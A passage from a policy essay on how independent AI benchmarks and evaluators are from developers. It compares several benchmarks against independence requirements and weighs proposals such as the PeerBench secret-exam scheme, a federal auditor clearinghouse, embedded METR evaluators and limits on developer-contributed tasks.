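|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authors and funders | Met: OpenAI, with outside scientists | Met: OpenAI, with the academics behind SWE-bench | Partly: Carnegie Mellon researchers, funders unclear | Met: CAISI |
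| Record of access | Failed: 160 questions are public, and OpenAI holds the rest | Failed: public, and three companies' models knew some answers | Failed: public | Unclear: CAISI holds the tasks but reached American models through cloud services |
| Grader from outside the tested companies | Unclear: an AI model marks the answers | Met: unit tests | Unclear, though a program can check whether an attack works | Met: CAISI's hidden test cases |
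| Choice before results | Failed: OpenAI filtered the questions with its own models | Partly: human ratings decided, but scores on the original set were public | Unclear | Unclear: CAISI reports an advance commitment without a dated record |
| Named maintainer | Unclear: OpenAI is the author, but could leave | Partly: the academics repair some faults | Unclear | Met: CAISI |
| Retirement rule | Unclear | Failed: OpenAI dropped it in February, and CAISI used it in July | Unclear, despite a reported score of 100% | Unclear |
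| Way to contest faults | Partly: anyone can read the public questions | Partly: anyone can read the tasks, but OpenAI named only a few of the faulty ones | Partly: anyone can read the tasks | Failed: outsiders cannot read the tasks |

A benchmark's failure doesn't always favour its author. OpenAI's filtering of FrontierScience probably hurt its own models. No developer supplies the grader for SWE-bench Verified, yet it still rejects good answers. PortBench is the most independent of developers, but CAISI has its own interest in showing an American lead, and none of the seven requirements would remove that interest.

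Public tests can't meet the second requirement, and it is hard for secret tests to meet the seventh. A benchmark could meet both by keeping its tasks secret while they are in use and publishing them afterwards.

### An examination hall for AI models

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a scheme of this kind modelled on supervised exams such as the SAT, the American university entrance test. A contributor writes a secret test with a scoring program, submits a digital fingerprint of both, and then runs every registered model on the test once. The server randomly picks at least three reviewers, who rate the test from −1 to 2. When the server retires a test, it publishes the tasks, the models' answers and the reviews.

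The reviews decide how much each test counts towards a model's score. The weight is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

where q is the average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation, built up from earlier tests. A newcomer with no reputation whose test gets a rating of 1 receives a weight of 0.7. An established contributor with a reputation of 200 gets 0.6 for a test rated 0. The formula therefore gives a mediocre test from a veteran almost as much influence as a good one from a newcomer, though Wohnig and colleagues say it is open to change.

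Developers would pay modest fees to submit models, and public money would support academic participation. Contributors and reviewers would put down deposits, which they would forfeit for misconduct. Contributors would choose the tasks and keep them private until the tasks were retired, while a central server would store the records. Wohnig and colleagues suggest NIST, MLCommons or a new nonprofit as the host. MLCommons would be a questionable choice, because its members include developers.

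Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for a developer to control the reviews. If one company secretly controlled a fifth of a large pool of reviewers, it would have a majority on about 10% of three-person panels. The system might not catch those reviewers, because it measures a reviewer's reputation by agreement with the consensus. If two colluding reviewers give a bad test a score of 2 and an honest reviewer gives it −1, the honest reviewer looks unreliable. An institutional email address can prove a contributor's identity, but it would not reveal that a developer was paying them.

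The secrecy is also incomplete because models answer through their developers' servers. A company could keep the questions from its first test and train its next model on them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this danger and write that the fairest arrangement would use tests written before a model's release, run all models at the same moment and then discard the questions. In their prototype, they instead prioritize immediate scores.

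At ClassEval's rate of five hours per task, writing 500 new tasks every three months would take 10,000 hours a year, the work of more than five full-time people. Wohnig and colleagues would keep open benchmarks for practice and everyday research, and use the secret exam only to certify results.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 policy memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees.

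Assigning auditors to developers would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones. Suppose ten honest auditors would give the same model different safety scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that knew which auditor was most generous and picked it would score about 8 points higher, on average, than if its auditor were assigned at random. An auditor would also have less reason to please a developer that had no say in its next job. Wohnig and colleagues cite Moody's, the credit-rating agency, as an example of credible oversight, but companies choose and pay Moody's to rate their bonds.

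None of the memo's four main recommendations settles who writes, chooses or holds the benchmarks. The accreditation standards could close this gap by requiring auditors to disclose where each test came from.

The memo proposes accreditation, government oversight and neutral assignment to protect against capture. But a company that dislikes its auditor could presumably leave an opt-in system, and fees from a few large developers might give them influence over the system's budget. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse could come under the same pressure.

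Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes putting the money in an independent nonprofit instead. The nonprofit would set the qualifications for assessors and approve evaluation methods, with advice from industry, academics and other nonprofits. This plan directly addresses the choice of methods, but it also gives developers a say in it.

### Independent testers can run dependent tests

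Either a developer or an independent evaluator can run a benchmark, regardless of who wrote it. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it used benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Most of the recent promises are about the evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

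Anthropic has given outsiders unusually deep access. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

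A team in this position can learn things that no benchmark would show, such as whether staff ignored a worrying result. It can also examine and criticise tests that Anthropic wrote. But the arrangement does not by itself produce an independent benchmark. It may make a held-out test harder to protect, because an evaluator who runs secret questions on a company's own computers may reveal them to the company.

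OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, Huo (2026) reports for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. She notes widespread questions about the field's science and its independence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and asks how to ensure that the results of access are useful. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Even if an evaluator read every internal document and found no sign of lying, the claim would still need a test that the model would have failed if it were dangerous. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

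Anthropic's agreement is also far from typical. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should also have funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. Applying these conditions to Accenture, a consulting company that evaluates Anthropic, would require checking what other work the two do together. Several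 signatories run evaluation organisations that could gain from agreements to embed evaluators, though the conditions would also apply to them. The letter would protect evaluators from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods, but it sets no condition on who writes the tests.

Rules that cover too little may achieve nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

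Even sound tests by independent evaluators may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and other outside evaluators. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, and only one case involved binding action.

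### How much should developers contribute?

A ban on developers' tests would lose a lot of knowledge. Developers wrote most of the scheming tests in Inspect Evals, and OpenAI was better placed than outsiders to find SWE-bench Verified's faults. If a government accepted only benchmarks with no developer's money, staff or software behind them, its measurements could easily get worse, because it would exclude FrontierScience and admit an academic test with a faulty answer key.

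A reasonable compromise is to let developers contribute tasks and have an outside body select, edit, hold and run them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already divides the work similarly. The outside body would also choose the subjects and commission tasks on any that developers had not covered, such as housing discrimination.

Each model should also skip its own developer's tasks. Suppose five developers contribute 100 tasks each, and one trains its model on its own tasks, raising the model's score on them by 10 points. If every model takes all 500 tasks, that model's overall score rises by 2 points, a gain that disappears if it skips its developer's 100 tasks.

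A developer could still contribute tasks that it knows its rivals will fail. If each rival scored 20 points lower on those 100 tasks than on the others, its overall score on the 400 tasks it takes would fall by 5 points, while the contributor's model would lose nothing. CAISI's statistical method would correct for much of this, because it would rate a task as difficult if every rival failed it. It would correct less for tasks aimed at a single competitor. The outside body could ask for several times as many tasks as it needs, try them on older models that it won't rank, and reject any batch on which one company's models do unusually badly.
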